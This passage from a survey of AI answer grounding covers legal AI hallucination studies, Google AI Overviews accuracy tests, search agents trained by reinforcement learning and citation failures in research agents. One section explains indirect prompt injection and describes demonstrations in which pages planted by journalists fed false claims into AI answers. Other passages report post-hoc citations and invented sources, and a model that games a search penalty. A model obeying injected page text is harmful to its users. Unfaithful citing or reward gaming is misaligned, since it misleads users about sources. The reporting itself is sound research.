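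### A valid case about an overruled one

The second failure comes from a trial run before the main test and isn't in the percentages above. The question was about the "undue burden" standard, which courts once used to judge state restrictions on abortion. The Supreme Court applied it in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and overruled *Casey* in 2022. Courts now use rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to meet.

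Lexis+ AI retrieved *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned. *Reynolds* describes the standard from *Casey*, and the generator presented that description as current law. A symbol in the citation list correctly marked *Reynolds* as good law, but it did not cover *Casey*, which had been overruled. The answer was therefore incorrect, even though it was grounded in the computer-science sense because the cited document did contain the standard.

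Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the main test, even though the three articles it cited all discuss the overruling of *Casey*, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

A lawyer can usually catch an invented case with a first check, searching for its name. *Reynolds* is harder to catch because the case exists, the link opens, the subject is right, the words "undue burden" are on the page and the symbol is favourable. To find the error, the lawyer has to notice that the rule originally came from another case and then look up what happened to that case. The error with *Luther v. Locke* is easier to find, but only for someone who opens the order and looks for the judge's name. A working link may discourage readers from looking further. Checking every claim this thoroughly takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

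### The vendors' replies and the newer products

Both companies disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. A legal blog quoted by LLRX criticized the companies for relying on unpublished internal data. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The company said it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free links, aTest that the link to *Luther v. Locke* would have passed.

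LLRX also cautions that the tested products are out of date. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. The figures of 17% and 33% describe tools from the spring of 2024 and shouldn't be applied to their successors.

A later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, came out in October 2025. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 research questions from law firms to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to practising lawyers who worked without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The overall score was

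score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × quality of citations + 0.1 × clarity and presentation

All four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. For accuracy alone, the specialised tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80%, and the lawyers scored 71%. The lawyers' accuracy figure comes from a press release by Alexi about its own result.

These scores are shares of the available points, not of answers without errors. An answer that reached the right conclusion with minor mistakes earned two of the three points for accuracy. A citation to law that had since changed could also earn two of three points, though Magesh and colleagues would have counted it as a hallucination. The lawyers also lost points because their answers were brief. On whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18%, largely because they left out the exceptions,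 while the AI products scored 80% to 100%.

The specialised tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on citations. ChatGPT could search the web in this test, so the comparison is between a closed library and the open web. ChatGPT's citations were better only on questions that needed the latest information, which a closed library may not yet contain.

Jurisdiction remained difficult even though the questions named the place whose law applied. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT did equally well on questions with one jurisdiction and with several. Some of the AI products also misread context. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a question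 about real estate, and the lowest score was 3%.

The results don't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Since a company has more reason to withdraw a bad result than a good one, the published scores may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

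### *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, documented errors in work prepared with CoCounsel. The defendant was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload district court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours and later prepared the reply brief in the same way. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the first file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they then found problems with three citations.

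| Authority cited | In the brief | In the authority itself |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines | A quotation that mere presence doesn't make someone a participant | No such words |
| *United States v. Washington* | A quotation, and a claim that the court reversed a longer sentence like this one | No such words, and the court upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | A quotation that nothing showed the defendant directing anyone | No such words, and the defendant had admitted directing others |

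All three authorities exist, so checking that the citations led to real documents would not have revealed a problem. The court in *Anthony* did set aside an increase, but the issue was how to count the people involved, which had no bearing on Farris's case. The lawyer admitted that the quotations came from the AI and that he hadn't checked the draft properly.

One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, and drafting a brief is a different task from answering a research question. But Magesh and colleagues had found the same kind of errors in the older tools, and the Sixth Circuit cited their study when it warned lawyers that products from trusted companies need checking too. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from another lawyer, which delayed the decision on Farris's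 sentence.

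## Google's AI Overviews, which answer from the open web

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, with links to web pages. A version of Google's language model Gemini writes them using material from the open web, where anyone can publish, whereas editors choose what goes into a legal database. Google began showing AI Overviews in 2024, and they now reach more than 2 billion people a month. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* says they present information "backed up by top web results".

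### From a query to a summary with links

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* quotes a recent Google document that describes how the system works. The system starts with an ordinary search and checks that the top pages are relevant. It then gives the model snippets from those pages, so the model may work from a few sentences rather than the whole article.

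The model can also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for herbicides, chemical-free ways to remove weeds and ways to prevent them. The model summarizes the combined results, and the system adds links to pages that support the summary. The system chooses which links to display partly for relevance and quality, and partly for a clear layout and varied sources. Before the overview appears, automated checks screen it for safety and compare its claims with web pages, data feeds and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts.

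If the system adds links after generating the text, a linked page may not be the source of a claim. The system might link to the page only because it covers the same subject.

A link that supports a claim can still mislead readers about where the claim came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from parametric memory and then add a plausible or even correct citation that it didn't use to produce the answer. Researchers call such a citation unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training that rewarded models for correct answers didn't lower the rate. They didn't test Google's system, so one in seven isn't an estimate for AI Overviews.

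### Oumi's test of 4,326 searches

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure how often AI Overviews are right. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reprints the Times's April article. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with short answers. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

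Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, however, the share whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Some reports misstate this second result. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, gives 37% and 56% as shares of all searches. Multiplying by the accuracy figures gives the actual shares:

| Overview | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
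|---|---|---|
| Correct, links fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, links don't fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

Oumi's own figure for the top right cell is 39%. So Google's newer model gave more correct answers, but readers could fully confirm fewer of them by following the links.

Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it contained, and as fully supported only if every claim in it had support. If an overview gives the right year for a bridge, with a good source, and adds an unsupported remark about the architect, it is correct but not fully supported. The share of correct overviews with no source for the answer itself may therefore be lower than 56%.

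Longer overviews could also account for part of the increase. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, 34% of overviews with four claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, as would 57% of those with eight. Oumi's account doesn't give the average length for either model, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from length.

Some of the errors began with poor sources. When asked in what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page of Marley's daughter that gave no date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. In another case, the overview found the right source but misreported it. It linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but said there was no record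 of his induction.

### Google's objections and the AI graders

The Star reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. Compared with the 9% in Oumi's test, this suggests that search prevents about two thirds of the errors. The comparison is rough, because The Star doesn't say which questions Google used, and AI Overviews run on a customised version of Gemini. But it is consistent with Google's statement that AI Overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone.

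A Google spokesperson said that Oumi's study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected selection from it. That is a fair answer to the first complaint but not the second. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so the 91% figure could understate accuracy on everyday searches. It could also overstate accuracy on questions that have no short, settled answer, which SimpleQA leaves out.

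GPT-5 judged whether each answer was correct, and HallOumi++, a model that Oumi hasn't released, judged whether the sources supported it. Oumi checked the support judgments by hand for only 25 correct overviews, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

A larger check of the public version, HallOumi, was less favourable. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human graders on 100 statements from AI Overviews. The humans judged 67 supported, while HallOumi judged only 54 supported. If HallOumi++ is as strict, Oumi's 56% is too high, though a newer version may have corrected this. Strict grading alone wouldn't explain why the share rose between the two rounds, unless the grading was harsher on Gemini 3's style of writing. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi and advertises them in its account of the study.

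### One claim in nine

*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, November 2026) reported a much lower figure, with about one claim in nine unsupported. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The team, at Washington University in St. Louis, collected trending US searches from Google Trends every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026. Of the 55,393 searches it ran, just over half were about sports, and 7,583 produced an AI Overview.

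xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 single claims. It then compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview linked to and assigned one of five labels.

| Label | Share | Claim in the overview | Linked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners* | Confirm it directly |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | Give that time for 2025 |
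| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | Disagree between 2023 and 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | Describe a loop around it, without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Don't mention AXS |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% that the team counted as unsupported. Two people regraded 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too lenient. When splitting the overviews into claims, Grok found about 83% of the facts in a sample of 100.

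Other features of the method make 11.0% more of an upper limit. The team didn't read linked social media posts or YouTube videos, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that linked to them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. The team also often saved linked weather forecasts hours or days after the search, so a temperature that was correct when the overview reported it might not match the saved page. Mostly for this reason, only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported.

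Better sources didn't solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues found little relation between a linked site's credibility and how well it supported the claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, the linked sites had an average credibility of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results. They were slightly less credible than the top three results.

The links themselves probably work better than they once did. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, described how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, including Gemini but not AI Overviews. The Tow Center gave them excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools seldom declined to answer and sometimes invented links. A year later, Xu and colleagues got text from more than 99% of the linked pages they tried to save,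 so almost all of those links led to real pages.

### Why the studies disagree

Agnoli and colleagues provide a third estimate. In September 2026, they put 3,611 health questions to Google and checked the answers with the public HallOumi, which classified 47.1% of the linked statements as supported. They raised this figure to 56.7% to correct for HallOumi's strictness, but the small human sample leaves a wide range, from 45% to 69%.

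| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Hard factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions, often long |
| Text checked | The extract that the link points to | Full linked pages, without social media | Pages linked to the statement |
| Claims supported | 67% | 89% | 57% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 44% of the correct ones | 42% | – |

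Much of the conflict between "one in nine" and "more than half" disappears when both studies' results are counted per overview. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of overviews, close to the 56% Oumi reported for correct overviews. The average overview in Xu and colleagues' study contained 13 claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only 22% of overviews (0.89¹³) would be fully supported. The actual share was 42%, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

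The results still differ for single claims, with Oumi finding 33% unsupported and Xu and colleagues finding 11%. One likely reason is that they checked different amounts of text. When Google's link pointed to a particular passage, as many do, Oumi checked only that passage, though it acknowledged that Gemini may have used more of the page. A festival date given elsewhere on the page would therefore count as unsupported in Oumi's test but supported in Xu and colleagues' test. The questions also differed. Many news pages report the result of last night's game, but few mention the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Xu and colleagues also counted vague support as support and used a different model as the grader.

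Oumi's measure is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking a link and looking at the highlighted sentence. A reader would have to go through all the linked pages, typically eight, to find as much support as Xu and colleagues did. Few people even click one link and look at the highlighted sentence. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

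All these figures describe earlier versions of the product, since Google announced a Gemini 4 update for Search in November 2026.

### Health answers with and without sources

The health study also tested whether better-supported overviews were more accurate. Its questions come from OpenAI's HealthBench, in which doctors wrote grading rules for each question, and GPT-4.1 applied those rules. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

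How well the links supported an overview had almost no correlation with its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, and only 0.06 on shorter questions. The 320 overviews without links scored 40.4%, and those with links scored 39.2%.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The web pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, in which case faithful summaries of them would score no higher. Gemini may rely mainly on its parametric memory. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which would require asking the same questions with search switched off. Whatever the cause, readers can't take links as a sign that a health answer is more likely to be right. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and none of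 the linked pages gave that advice.

### How false pages become answers

So far the errors have mostly come from overviews that don't match their sources. An overview that accurately summarizes a false page is also wrong, and no editor removes false pages from the open web before Google summarizes them.

Jokes caused the best-known early failures. In May 2024, AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke, and eating a small rock every day, based on an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Both texts matched the questions closely, which made a retriever likely to select them. People recognise such jokes from the site, the tone and their own knowledge, but a short snippet removes much of that context. AI Overviews still often cite forums and social media. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites, though wrong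 overviews cited Facebook only slightly more often than correct ones (7% against 5%).

Comparing several pages catches a false claim only if the pages are independent. Suppose each of three pages has a 20% chance of containing a certain error. If their writers worked independently, the chance that all three contain it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the first, that chance is 20%, but the claim appears to have three sources.

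Language models make this kind of copying easy. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray, who works on search at the marketing agency Amsive, describes asking the AI search engine Perplexity for industry news. It reported a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a change to Google's ranking system that never took place. Both of its sources were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Other sites repeated the story, and ChatGPT and AI Overviews later described the update's effects as fact. Ray's theory is that one AI-written article invents a detail, automated sites rewrite it, and each new version becomes a source for later answers. The example fits this theory, but Ray didn't trace the copying from site to site or measure how common it is.

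### Planted falsehoods and instructions

People can also plant false pages. In January 2026, Ray published an article about another invented Google update, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real, with Ray's site as the only source. When Ray asked about the pizza, the overview connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

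The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing with a less prominent website. In an article that SoylentNews reposted, he describes publishing a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

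Google replied that hardly anyone would make such a search, and that results can be worse in a "data void", where few or no reliable pages cover the subject. The experiments with small open models described earlier support the second point, since a false passage misled the models far less often when a correct one came with it. No correct page contradicted the hot-dog ranking, but the same is true of many searches that people do make, about a new company, a little-known product or an event from that morning.

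Retrieved text can contain instructions as well as false statements. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved text in a single input, so it can follow a sentence on a web page as if it were the user's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking whether the page supports the answer won't necessarily reveal the injection, because the instruction may affect what the model leaves out or recommends.

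Ray's and Germain's demonstrations show that planting a false statement on a web page can work, but not how often. To succeed, the retriever has to select the page and the model has to accept the statement. Lai and Huang's experiment, described earlier, measured only acceptance, which was 92.0% for GPT-5.1 on events after its training data ended. If a search engine selected only a planted page about such an event in one search out of 100, about 0.9% of searches would produce the planted answer. Defences that keep planted pages out of the results therefore matter most on new subjects.

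## Planning the search apart from answering, and agents that learn to do both

Some questions take several searches, with later searches depending on earlier results. To find the current age of the youngest chess grandmaster, for example, a system must identify the player before looking up their date of birth. Kietkajornrit and colleagues' four-stage system has a separate planner that works out these steps in advance. The main alternative is a single model trained end to end to decide when to search and when to answer.

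### A planner trained without answers

The planner is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote its training examples, one plan for each of 1,596 questions. Each plan lists fact requests and a few abstract steps for combining the results. A request is either a short web search or a calculation on earlier results. The team checked by hand that the plans contained no answers or retrieved evidence.

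For the question "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?", the first steps of the plan are to find out who the CEO is and compare the name with Musk's. The next steps are to find a start date and today's date. A planner trained on such examples should learn to check a question's premise.

The planner is "without knowledge" only in the sense that this extra training adds no facts. It still has the many facts Qwen3-8B had already learned. The later stages use the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and only their instructions stop them from answering from parametric memory.

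### One question through the four stages

On January 7, 2026, the team asked the system, "What is the current age of the youngest grandmaster of chess?" The expected answer was 16, based on reading "youngest" as the youngest person ever to earn the title.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Planning | Four requests: the youngest grandmaster, that player's date of birth, today's date, and the age on that date |
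| Retrieval | Google results for the first three requests |
| Extraction | Abhimanyu Mishra; February 5, 2009; January 7, 2026 |
| Aggregation | Abhimanyu Mishra is 16 years old |

The system handles the requests in order and copies each result into the later requests that need it, so the second search is for Abhimanyu Mishra's date of birth. Qwen3-8B also calculates the age, although an ordinary program could do this more reliably.

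A different plan for the same question failed. An untrained planner, allowed to reason before writing the plan, merged the first two requests into a search for "youngest chess grandmaster's date of birth". The search returned another player's birthday, May 29, 2006, and the system correctly calculated its answer of 19 from that date. The aggregator received only the date, without a name that might have revealed the mistake.

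The trained planner also succeeded partly by luck. Its reasoning steps refer to the youngest current grandmaster, who could be someone younger than the record holder, but its search still returned the record holder.

### Twelve correct answers out of 111

The main test was SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions revised until several strong models failed every attempt. One question is how many NBA players have had a 60-point game in the regular season since 2023.

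| System | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, no search | 2 (1.8%) | 159.9 seconds |
| Four stages, untrained planner that reasons first | 4 (3.6%) | 107.9 seconds |
| Four stages, untrained planner | 7 (6.3%) | 41.1 seconds |
| Four stages, trained planner | 12 (10.8%) | 27.8 seconds |

Training the planner made the system faster, partly because it no longer had to repair badly formatted plans. The system answered only five more questions correctly, which could be chance. OpenAI's o3 with ChatGPT's built-in search scored 17.1% in the test creators' own study, though on an earlier release of the questions.

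The table also has no row for Qwen3-8B with search but without separate stages, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the stages and how much from having a search engine.

Kietkajornrit and colleagues describe some errors but don't count them by stage. They attribute malformed plans and endless reasoning loops to the untrained planner that reasons first, and they warn that a failed search can directly affect the answer. One of their main arguments for separation is that it makes faults easier to find, so a breakdown of the 99 wrong answers by stage would have helped show whether to work on the planner or the search.

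### Training one model to search and answer

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to do all of this in one continuous text. The model writes some reasoning, then either a search query or a final answer between special markers. After a query, a program fetches three Wikipedia passages and inserts them into the text, and the model continues writing. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a step limit.

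The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. It includes no bonus for good queries or penalty for unnecessary searches.

In one version of the training, called GRPO, the model attempts each question several times. The program then scores each attempt against the others:

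A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

where r is the attempt's reward. If one of five attempts is right, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right attempt scores +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Training raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in the successful attempt and lowers it for the others. The retrieved passages don't count, much as the inserted database values didn't count in LMLM's training. When the researchers let them count, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

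The Search-R1 paper compares Search-R1 with a fixed RAG pipeline that used the same 7-billion-parameter model family, retriever and copy of Wikipedia. The table averages the results over three sets of general questions and four sets of questions that take several steps to answer.

| System | General questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning, no search | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
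| Fixed RAG, untrained, one search | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

Search-R1 gained most on multi-step questions, where a single search often can't find everything. But unlike the fixed pipeline, it was trained on similar questions and could search repeatedly. The comparison can't separate these two effects or show how a trained pipeline with several searches would have done. The 43.1% is also the best result from four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1. The other three scored between 35.0% and 39.6%, still above the pipeline.

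### What a reward for the answer alone teaches

In GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same score. If the model makes two useless searches and then a third that finds the answer, training reinforces all three equally.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined what a 3-billion-parameter model learned from this kind of reward. In 23.4% of its attempts, the model either skipped searching, repeated a query or wrote an unusable one. Of those attempts, 19.8% reached the right answer, compared with 52.0% of the rest. Poor searching may not explain the whole difference, since harder questions could lead to both bad searches and wrong answers.

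The team then split training into two stages. The first rewarded the model for retrieving text that contained the answer, and the second rewarded it for answering correctly. This cut the share of flawed attempts to 7.0% and raised average accuracy from 33.6% to 36.3%. Rewarding both at once gave an average accuracy of only 35.0%. If the first stage went on too long, retrieval kept improving but the answers suddenly got worse.

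So separating searching from answering during training can help even if one network does both. The benefit was modest. With 7 billion parameters, the two-stage model reached 41.8%, up from 39.6%, but Jin and colleagues had reached 43.1% with another reinforcement learning method and a different starting model.

Other researchers separate searching from answering completely. *s3* (2025) trains only the searcher and leaves the model that writes the answer unchanged. *QAgent* (2025) argues that training an agent on its own final answers makes it less useful as a search component for other models. It rewards the agent for how well an unchanged generator answers from the documents the agent retrieves.

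Like a test that counts only correct answers, an exact-match reward also discourages abstention.

### The case for a single model

Supporters of a single model argue that every fixed boundary discards information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this mathematically. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single model's input, and M a message that one component writes from C for the next. Then

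I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't reveal more about the answer than the text it came from, and it may reveal less. In the failed chess example, the search results probably named the player born on May 29, 2006, but the extractor passed on only the date.

The inequality describes what an ideal reader could learn from C. Real models use long, noisy inputs imperfectly, so a good summary can help them. Tran and Kiela expect separate components to become competitive in such cases. The inequality is also not an argument against fetching new documents, which add information missing from C.

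A test of this argument on multi-step questions without search gave both designs the same total number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, a single model averaged 39.0%, and a chain of a planner, several workers and an aggregator averaged 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, the chain scored higher, 36.4% to 29.0%, but the models did almost no useful reasoning at that length. At every limit above 100 tokens, the single model was either the best or statistically tied with the best. This supports the view that some reported gains from dividing the work come from using more computation.

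Supporters also argue that a strong model can be better than a designer at judging when another search is worthwhile. Tang, Li and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) that a pipeline with one search can't recover from a bad first query. A model that reads the results can try a different query. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes systems that extend end-to-end training to much longer web searches.

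Letting a model change course during a search helps only if the model does it well. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared a fixed pipeline with a model that had instructions but no special training for search. The model was better at rewording questions, scoring 55.6 against 52.8 for the ranking of retrieved documents. On two of the four datasets, the pipeline led by 49.5 to 43.9 because of its reranker. The model repeated its search only 10% of the time, and when it did, an average of 53% of the documents stayed the same. When it had to check claims against Wikipedia, it searched for only 49.3% of the claims that called for a search, compared with 84.4% for the pipeline. It also used an average of 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline.

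Another argument is that models will need separate components less as they accept longer inputs and recall facts better. A model that can take in whole pages doesn't need another component to extract short passages from them, and it doesn't need to look up facts it recalls reliably.

Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewarding correct closed-book answers given without written reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, even though they had removed test questions about any fact in the training questions. On Natural Questions, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 39.1%.

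The training mostly made stored facts easier to recall. One or two attempts after training often did as well as 16 or 32 attempts before it, and with 256 attempts the difference largely disappeared. On SimpleQA, whose facts these models rarely know, accuracy stayed at about 4%. Better recall can therefore replace some searches, but not searches for facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training.

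Given this finding, reinforcement learning may have improved Search-R1's recall as well as its searching. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the same kind of training without search raised the average score of one 7-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions, from 18.1% to 27.1%.

### How research agents fail

Commercial "deep research" agents run many searches, then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. A second language model judged that the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, a gap similar to the one in Google's AI Overviews. The method may be too strict, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences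 before it.

More searching made citations less reliable. As the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. If so, systems still need to track which page each fact came from, even with a long input.

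Some cited pages don't exist. In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers on video and cited an invented web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy. This test can wrongly include real pages that the archive never saved.

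By this measure, 10.7% of the addresses from two deep research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary search models. The difference therefore reflects particular products more than deep research in general.

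Early mistakes can also spread through a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems that divide the work among several components. Of the claims that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. In one chain of errors, a search component invented a claim, and later components faithfully repeated it.

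However, most errors started late in the process. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the component that assembled it. About 30% of that component's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. These figures depend on a language model's judgments, which exactly matched human labels for 38 of 50 sentences.

AI-Q's intermediate notes were even less reliable: 70.8% of the sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 3.8% of the extracts copied from single documents. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with the extracts, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument about lost information, but the components stayed separate and only what passed between them changed. Adding one instruction not to use uncited information worked about as well.

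Agents can also fail to stop. *SAAS* (2026) describes training in which a model attempts each question with and without search and is penalised for searches it doesn't need. The penalty comes only after the model has learned to reason, because a model penalised earlier may improve its score by hardly searching at all. In Rao and colleagues' preliminary tests, a small model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing the same invented web addresses for up to 14 rounds, even though it had a tool that identified them as invented. More capable models with the tool reduced broken links to under 1%. These studies measure wasted effort, but not how often an agent correctly reports that the evidence is missing.

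### The missing comparison

A fair test of the two designs would use the same language model, training questions, documents, number of searches and token budget for both. It would score correctness and grounding separately. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, to test whether each system stops and abstains.

None of the comparisons described here meets all these conditions. The Search-R1 experiment used an untrained pipeline with one search, and the planner experiment did not include a model trained end to end. Tran and Kiela matched the reasoning budgets but left out search. Ferrazzi and colleagues included search but did not match costs.

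Integration would have the better case if the single model gave more correct answers in a fair test and its sources supported them equally well. Separation would have the better case if it matched the single model's accuracy with better-supported answers, or if engineers could use its records to fix more errors. The result may differ between simple questions with a predictable search path and open-ended research.

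BrowseComp-Plus, which Tang and colleagues describe, already provides part of the necessary test. It fixes the document collection and identifies the supporting documents, so researchers can measure the retriever and the agent's decisions separately. Few studies of new systems use such tests yet. Tang and colleagues add that, to prove a search helped, researchers have to show that the model couldn't answer without the document and that the document changed its answer.

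## Handing the logic to a solver

In the systems described so far, a language model draws the final conclusion even when other components find the facts. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) give that step to a solver, such as a theorem prover. They use the language model mainly to translate the problem into logic, a translation known as autoformalization.

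### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Most of these systems use first-order logic, which describes things by their properties and relations. In its notation, ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is an x", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

Suppose that in a certain club, every member who has paid may vote. Ana is a member. Ben is a member and has paid. A correct translation is

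∀x ((Member(x) ∧ Paid(x)) → MayVote(x))

Member(Ana)

Member(Ben) ∧ Paid(Ben)

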